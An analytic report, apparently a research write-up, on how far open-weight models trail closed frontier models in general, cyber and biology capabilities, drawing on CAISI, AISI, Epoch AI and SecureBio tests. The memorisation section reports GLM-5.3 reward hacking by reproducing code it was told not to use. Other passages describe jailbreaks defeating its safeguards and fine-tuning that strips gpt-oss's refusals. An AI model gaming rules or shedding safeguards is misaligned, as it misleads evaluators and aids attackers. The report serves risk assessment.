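| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months (yaroslavvb) | 6 months (CAISI) |
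| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months, provisional ECI (scaling01) |

The Intelligence Index gives a lag roughly three to six months shorter each time, partly because it emphasizes programming and agent tasks. The other reasons concern how developers prepare for tests, who reports the scores, how hard the tests are, and which models are available to test.

### Public tests and private tests

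Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in developers' training data. Developers can also build practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark, which Cloutier and colleagues describe as easy. Either way, the score rises more than the underlying ability. Closed developers can do the same, so this affects the measured lag only if open-weight developers do it more or gain more from it.

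The comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests that in spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI also cites weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason its own four-month estimate may be too low.

But private benchmarks tend to test different things from public ones. All three reasoning benchmarks among the 17 were private, so the longer lag could partly reflect a weakness in reasoning. It is fairer to compare a public and a private test of the same skill, and CAISI's July results include both for software engineering. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real bug reports from well-known programs. PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, tests how well a model translates a working program into another programming language.

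| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 42% | 61% | 78% |

If we treat the scores as chances of success, GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. But Opus 4.8's odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The difference in GPT-5.5's lead between the two tests may therefore reflect that model's particular strengths as much as GLM-5.2's preparation for public tests.

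Private tests aren't always hidden from closed developers either. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. If closed developers benefit from this, private tests overstate how far open-weight models lag.

There is also a clear counterexample in a private test of long office assignments. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 second on it, behind only Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The previous Kimi model had scored 732 points lower on the same Elo-style scale, an enormous difference. Moonshot can't have memorised questions it never saw, but it may have trained on similar office work.

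Unusual tasks are harder to prepare for. In one such test, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and in September 2026 open-weight models trailed the frontier by about seven months. The test is small, with 60 photographs of only three pieces of furniture, but the lag is close to CAISI's estimate.

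### Scores that developers report themselves

According to DeepSeek's published results, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded from its own tests that the model was eight months behind. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

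The developers' individual numbers seem to be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, and Artificial Analysis measured a slightly higher 67%, according to 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

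The choice of tests can mislead readers who count wins. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None covered very long documents, cyber, biology or serious mathematics. Because the list leaves out the area where Epoch AI found Kimi K3 weakest, winning on 19 of the 35 benchmarks doesn't show that it is better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

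### CAISI's undisclosed tests

CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is among the longest in the table, and outsiders can't fully check it because nobody else can run PortBench. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but its July report contained only a short summary. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, so a critic may suspect it of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly.

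CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and didn't select them by their results. This answers the suspicion that it ran many tests and kept the unflattering ones. But it doesn't show that PortBench is a fair test of software engineering, or that five equally weighted subjects are the right definition of general ability.

CAISI's eight-month estimate also has some support beyond PortBench, from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning test that belongs to an independent foundation. When CAISI ran the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and Opus 4.6 scored 63%, although DeepSeek's own figures put the two models about level.

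The set of tests also changed between evaluations. The July results for GLM-5.2 no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done poorly, and added a new hacking benchmark. The fall in the estimated gap from eight months to six could come partly from that change, so it doesn't necessarily mean that open-weight models caught up by two months.

### Tests that are too easy

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models once they all get nearly everything right. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that both open and closed models had effectively solved by 2024. Such a test shows that open-weight models have reached the level it requires, but not how far ahead the best closed models have moved since.

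GLM-5.2 looks like a frontier model on some tests but falls far behind on PortBench. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 91%, the same as Opus 4.8 to the nearest point and 4 points below GPT-5.5. On three sets of competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 and every model CAISI compared it with scored at least 95%. On PortBench, where there was still room to improve, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5 and the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview.

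The same pattern appeared in November 2025, when CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the model scored within a point of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. On SWE-Bench Verified, which was then much harder for models than it is now, it trailed them by 7 and 11 points.

Item response theory reduces the problem, which is one reason CAISI and Epoch AI can report longer lags than the raw scores would suggest. The method doesn't help if every test in the set is easy.

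### Faults in running open-weight models

Most of the errors described so far make open-weight models look better than they are, but hosting problems can make them look worse. A closed model runs on its developer's own well-tested service, while testers of an open-weight model have to set up the software themselves or pay another company to run it. Mistakes in that setup can lower the scores without any obvious sign of failure.

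This matters most for private tests. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid the Chinese developers' own services and use outside hosting companies that promise not to store the data. If those companies run the models badly, the lag on private benchmarks will look longer than it is. This may explain some of the four-month difference between public and private tests, but how much is unknown.

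CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, with the developers' recommended settings. It reproduced the GPQA scores the developers had published, which rules out a serious fault in its setup. But GPQA consists of short questions, so this check could miss a subtler fault that appears only after hours of work with tools.

Even the wording of the prompt can affect the estimated gap. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had written for GLM-5.2, and the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On a test where the leading models are only a few points apart, a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a gap that a user could quickly close by adding it.

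### Closed models that developers hold back

All the estimates in the table depend on which models testers can access. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. The public had to wait until 9 June for Claude Fable 5. scaling01 estimates that the two models were about equally capable, with ECI scores of 161 and 160.

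Amazon Ergo could be about six to nine months behind the frontier, depending on the starting date. Its weights came out on 1 December, 175 days after Fable 5, which it matched. If Mythos Preview was as good as Fable 5 on the same index, the lag is 238 days from Mythos Preview's announcement and 280 from its first use inside Anthropic.

The later date is often the right one for judging who can misuse a model, because only selected organisations had access to this level of ability until June. The February date is better for measuring how far Anthropic was ahead of its followers.

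Holding models back doesn't always change the measured lag. Kimi K3 was well below Mythos Preview, so its backward-looking lag was the same with or without Mythos Preview in the data. Holding models back also doesn't easily explain a shrinking gap, because developers have always waited between training and release. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate the equivalent delay for Mythos and Fable 5 at 114 days.

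### The range for public tests, private tests and real work

Evidence from public tests supports a lag of three to six months, and the lag in programming tends to be at the short end of that range. The lag can drop to about two months just after a strong open-weight release, as it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

On private tests, a lag of six to ten months is more realistic. The lower part of that range comes from CAISI's mixed sets of public and private tests, and the upper part comes from the eight private benchmarks. Lags on individual tests can fall well outside the range. For example, Kimi K3's lag on office assignments was 37 days.

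Nobody has measured how many months open-weight models lag on real work. The closest substitute is GDPval-AA, which tests models on producing the kinds of documents professionals make. Fable 5 led Kimi K3 on it by 92 Elo points, so it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 20 points behind Opus 5.5, close to an even contest. The gap was larger on very long inputs. Mozilla reported that when models had to find several facts scattered through about a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%.

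Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect substitute for real tasks. Closed developers also have more business customers, whose feedback shows them where their models fail in practice. The lag of six to ten months measured on private tests is therefore the better guide for long or unfamiliar work, and the true lag could be longer. For routine programming and standard office documents, the lag is probably closer to the three to six months measured on public tests.

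## How far behind are open-weight models in cyberattack capability?

In 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyberattack capability, about the same lag as in general ability. The lag data is better for hacking than for other dangerous capabilities, partly because hacking is easy to test safely. A tester can have a model attack an isolated computer and use software to check whether the attack worked. Open-weight models come closest to the frontier on short, self-contained problems and are further behind when they have to carry an attack through a whole network.

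### Short hacking tasks

The 70 short tasks in AISI's July 2026 comparison cover skills such as finding flaws in software, breaking encryption and working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. A model could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt.

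GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. It matched them at each of the four difficulty levels as well as on average. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in similar internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk, though the newer figures come from only two open-weight models.

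Using different tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking. That put it four months behind in cyber, compared with six months in overall ability. It still trailed the best closed models at the time by a wide margin. On capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, compared with 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 70% for GPT-5.5.

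A Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder measured the difficulty of 291 tasks by how long they take a human expert. Open models were 5.7 months behind the best models. The length of task that the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long.

### Attacks on a simulated network

A real intrusion requires using many such skills in the right order. To test whether models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack by itself. The range called "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

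GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier in cyberattack capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on the range, compared with five on the short tasks.

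In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same range. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, and the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten.

Lags can be longer on long attacks because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had one chance at each. A model that completes one run in ten would succeed at 93% of individual steps, and a model that completes seven in ten would succeed at 99%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps, even though the better model would finish the whole attack seven times as often.

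Some steps are much harder than others, as GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests. AISI's data don't show whether a stalled model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for forecasts, because if one missing skill holds a model back, its successor could learn that skill and suddenly get much further. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has fewer ranges. Ten runs is also a small sample, so one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

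The security-testing company Irregular found a similar pattern with other tests. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short technical tasks and less well on multi-stage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

### What simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a path to the goal exists, and the attacker starts inside the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded from Kimi K3's one success only that the model can attack small, vulnerable and weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

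Active defence can make a difference. In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fended off OpenAI models that tried to break in, though this took real effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These omissions make every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended target. They change the lag only if open-weight models are better or worse than closed ones at avoiding detection, which AISI's ranges don't measure.

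### Turning software flaws into working attacks

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well models write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 capabilities that the exploits achieve, from triggering a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on someone else's machine.

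Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20. The joint report doesn't give the gap in months, but Kimi K3's lag on this test was longer than 111 days. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for which CAISI had measured a score of 57%, 111 days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights.

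The Decoder suggests a reason why Kimi K3 was so much weaker in hacking than in general ability. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused its developer, Moonshot, of training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. If so, the classifiers held back one model from one developer, and within weeks Z.ai released an open-weight model that was much better at writing exploits.

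That model was GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

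Japan's AI Safety Institute ran ExploitBench on three models, with one attempt per flaw. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives the results:

| | Average score | Flaws on which the model reached the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 0 |

GLM-5.3 scored about 61% in CAISI's test, which counted the best of three attempts at each flaw. Even that score is below the 76% that the top American models averaged in July.

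In a direct comparison by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, AsiaOne reported. If we treat those results as equal, the lag in writing exploits was 4.7 months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge, because it sells closed models and restricted Mythos Preview itself, but the lag implied by its results is close to CAISI's estimate.

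The extra safety work on GLM-5.3 seems to have achieved little. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own protected models.

### A wrong setting can hide the ability

The Japanese institute's first run gave the opposite result, with GLM-5.3 scoring 0.61 points out of 16 and the older GLM-5.2 scoring 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings in the test software that affected how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. The institute doesn't know which of the three changes mattered most.

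A tester who stopped after the first run would have concluded that open-weight models were falling further behind. AISI expects its own setup also slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it didn't look for the best settings for each one. Attackers can keep adjusting the settings and tools until something works, so a low score is weak evidence that an open-weight model lacks an ability.

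### Memorised code and broken rules

In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks modelled on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate assessment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten, according to AsiaOne. The tests weren't identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that GLM-5.3 was well behind in long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. That would make the lag at most eight and a half months.

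Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 finds flaws that testers have deliberately inserted into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, reconstructing parts of the original code from memory contributed to the result. A model that has memorized the original code can compare it with the altered version, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code. The tests did not prohibit this. In another set of tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking the rules that were supposed to make the result meaningful.

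Memorisation could inflate other scores. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and the Japanese institute warns that its models may have seen the patches, analyses or even exploits for them during training. The effect on the lag is unclear, because Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code. An attacker can still benefit from a memorised flaw if the target runs an old version of the program. Memorisation is much less useful for attacking private software or finding undiscovered flaws.

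### The cost of an attack

Open-weight models were also cheaper than the closed models they matched. AISI compared costs at the developers' advertised prices:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full run on the simulated network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| Full run on the simulated network | $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
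| Short task that both models always solve | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The price of a full run doesn't reflect how far the model gets, so the short tasks are the fairer comparison. On those, GLM-5.2 cost less than half as much as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about 1/45 as much as Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

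A low price lets an attacker make up for some of the lag by spending more per task. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the study's rate of progress, that increase equals ten months of improvement. If open-weight models gain as much from a larger budget, an attacker who uses five times as many tokens could do more with one than someone on the smaller budget could do with the best closed model. The closed model would still be ahead at equal budgets.

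A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Extra attempts help most when the attacker can work in private. An attacker writing an exploit on their own computer loses only money when a try fails, whereas a failed try inside a company's network may alert the defenders.

In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the updates that contained them. Defenders who find and fix a flaw during the preparation window therefore also have to get the fix to users before someone turns it into an attack.

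### Do the estimates agree?

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than CAISI does. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, found that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models and matched the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. They used the Cyber ECI, a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing.

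| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal cyber tests | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models up to early 2026 | 291 tasks of different lengths | 5.7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step network attack | More than 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
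| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates for 2026 agree fairly well, given how different the tests are. But the disagreement of two or three months over GLM-5.3 matters more than its size suggests, because it affects whether anyone can now download the level of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind when its weights were released, it would match the frontier of late April, just after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has observed. A lag of six or seven months would instead place it at the frontier of February, before those jumps.

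A small difference in scores could explain the disagreement. The lag is 4.7 months if an evaluator finds GLM-5.3 level with Mythos Preview, but 6.7 months if the evaluator finds it slightly weaker and the closest match is a model from early February, such as Opus 4.6. The date from which the lag is counted could also explain the disagreement. Mythos Preview was 6.3 months old on 16 October, when Lee and Barry published their estimate, so a lag counted back from that day would be consistent with CAISI's figure.

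Anthropic's comparison supports the shorter lag for writing exploits, and Irregular's results suggest a longer one for complete attacks. Most likely, GLM-5.3 is about as good as the April models at writing exploits but worse at carrying out complete attacks.

### Sudden jumps at the frontier

In July, AISI warned that the four-to-seven-month lag it had estimated couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's jumps. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those jumps, so its lag didn't show how hard the next level would be to reach.

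Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models stayed five months behind that trend, they would match it twelve months after its announcement, in April 2027. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months directly to the announcement date instead gives a match between August and November 2026. The two forecasts differ by at least five months, about as long as the lag itself. The second was much better for writing exploits, since GLM-5.3 came close in under five months. For long attacks, Irregular's results suggest that open-weight models still hadn't matched Mythos Preview by late October. One jump is too little evidence to show which method will work better next time.

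## How far behind are open models in biology and chemistry?

On tests of laboratory knowledge in 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by about three months in routine molecular biology and by more than seven months in rare expert knowledge. These estimates are rougher than the estimate of four to seven months for hacking, because each comes from a single test that different groups ran in different ways. They also don't measure the ability that matters most, helping someone make a weapon. Nobody can safely let a volunteer try to produce a dangerous virus, so evaluators test the knowledge and skills such a person would need.

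### Scores on laboratory knowledge

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, wrote four widely used tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine laboratory methods, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical work with viruses, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. In these three tests, the model must pick all the correct statements from a list and no incorrect ones. A list of six statements allows 63 answers, so guessing scores almost nothing. Human experts typically score between 20% and 35%. The fourth test, World-Class Biology (WCB), asks for written answers to research questions that only a few specialists could answer.

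In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 with its external content filter switched off. In November, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models, including Beam, the company's first release.

| Test | Human experts | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model | Time to match GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | About 3 months |
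| WCB | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | More than 6 months, unfinished |
| HPCT | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) | Probably more than 6 months, unfinished |
| VCT | 21.1% (text only) | 52.0% (with images) | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, text only) | Cannot be calculated |

On MBCT, GPT-5.5 scored higher than any earlier closed model that had answered most of the questions. Kimi K3's weights were due about three months after GPT-5.5 came out. The lag is shorter if Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 59%, or some untested open-weight model reached that level before Kimi K3. It could also be much longer, because Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, refused more than half of the questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. If it would have done as well on the rest, the lag is 14 months.

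The lag on WCB also depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, refused about 16% of the questions and got 56.2% of the others right. If refusals count as wrong answers, its score falls to about 47%, and Kimi K3 matched that score seven and a half months later. If they don't count, no open-weight model in the comparison had matched GPT-5.2 after more than ten months. The second figure is closer to a lag in knowledge, although the refused questions may have been unusually hard or easy. The two groups also graded the written answers differently, with Reflection AI using a jury of three open-weight models.

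The HPCT lag is less certain because Reflection AI used a July 2026 version of the test, whose questions may differ from those SecureBio used in April. The VCT scores can't be used to estimate a lag in months because GPT-5.5's score is from the full test, in which many questions include images, while the open-weight models' scores are from only the text questions in a later version.

A longer lag for rare knowledge would fit the pattern in general ability, where open-weight models do best on familiar kinds of problems. Open-weight models also trail in analysing research data. *BioStudyBench* (2026) gave models the data from recent biomedical studies and checked whether the models reached the published results. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, passed 81% of the 25 tasks, while three of the four closed models passed between 93% and 95%. The tasks were harmless research questions, and without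 a date for when closed models first reached 81%, the scores don't show how long the lag is.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models only about four months ahead of open ones, but it doesn't explain how SecureBio arrived at this number, which may refer to general ability. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a range of four to eight months for general ability, based on outside data. Such figures are still a reasonable guide to biology if progress there follows progress elsewhere, as *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reported from SecureBio's tests.

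### OpenAI's worst-case study

The scores above are for models as released. Someone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so these scores may understate what it can do. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how capable an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

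They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for answering harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser more effectively. For comparison, they tested a version of OpenAI's closed o3 that didn't refuse, along with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

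The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Since o3 came out in April, this implies a lag of just under four months, but only for an attacker who could repeat OpenAI's training.

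OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because other open-weight models were already nearly as capable. It hadn't given those models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated them. This strengthens OpenAI's conclusion, since the same training would have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. It also means that open-weight models as a group may have been closer to o3 than the study suggests.

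The weakness of such comparisons is that the baseline moves, so a long series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging absolute risk as well. Reflection AI used a similar comparison with existing open-weight models when it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". It ran its biology tests with Beam's refusal training in place, so they are less informative than OpenAI's study about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

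### Stricter safeguards on closed models

In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July 2025. It treated the model as having "High" biological capability, which it defines as giving novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level.

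Judging by general ability, open-weight models probably matched ChatGPT Agent about nine months after its release. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was level with GPT-5, which came out a few weeks after ChatGPT Agent. In July 2026, Kimi K3 outscored GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model than ChatGPT Agent, on MBCT, which suggests that the lag in routine laboratory knowledge was at most about a year.

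Matching scores don't prove that the open-weight models are dangerous. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and no test score marks the point at which a model starts to help novices. But if the precaution was justified in July 2025, it was equally justified by mid-2026 for open-weight models, which anyone could download by then.

Most of those models also refuse few dangerous questions. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark contains 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model refused 47% of the requests it should have, the highest rate of any open-weight model tested, and GLM-5.2 refused 33%. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of them. Reflection AI later measured 61% for the same gpt-oss model, 65% for Beam and 77% for an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer. The 14-point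 difference for gpt-oss shows how much the result depends on the test setup, but the two newer models seem more cautious.

CAISI put its own sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident, detailed answer would have counted as a full answer even if it was wrong. Public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a refusal) often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

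Refusal rates are a poor guide to what someone willing to retrain an open-weight model can get from it, as OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed. They matter more for people who download the model and ask. During the three months when SecureBio was finishing BioTIER, the refusal rate of the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because Google added a filter to its service. SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

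### Removing hazardous data before training

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of them by filtering the training data. An attacker can't recover knowledge the model never learned just by removing its refusals. Filtering could therefore lengthen the lag in biology without delaying open-weight models in mathematics or programming.

OpenAI mildly filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing hazardous material and roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had no substantial effect. A model can presumably learn most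 of a subject from half the texts about it, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from much stricter filtering.

Some evidence supports that benefit. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), cited by Wallace and colleagues, reports that filtering training data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. But a model can often look up the missing facts online, and OpenAI found that web browsing substantially raised scores on its biological risk tests. Filtering should work best for knowledge that is hard to find online and for models that run without internet access.

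Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. One unlearning method lowered scores on a public test of hazardous knowledge while largely preserving general ability, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The review recommends testing models again after adversarial fine-tuning, since a low score on the released version doesn't show that the knowledge has been permanently removed.

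Any of these methods would delay the spread of dangerous knowledge only if every leading open-weight developer used it, because an attacker can choose the least filtered model. When Reflection AI described Beam's safety training in November 2026, it listed filters for personal information, sexual content and material on carrying out cyberattacks, but none specifically for hazardous biology. Beam scored highest of the 13 open-weight models on HPCT, the test about pathogens of particular concern.

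### Protein and genome models

Specialised biological models learn from data such as protein structures and DNA sequences rather than ordinary text. They predict how a protein folds or propose new proteins. Scientists use them to develop medicines, but some of these models could also help an expert design something harmful.

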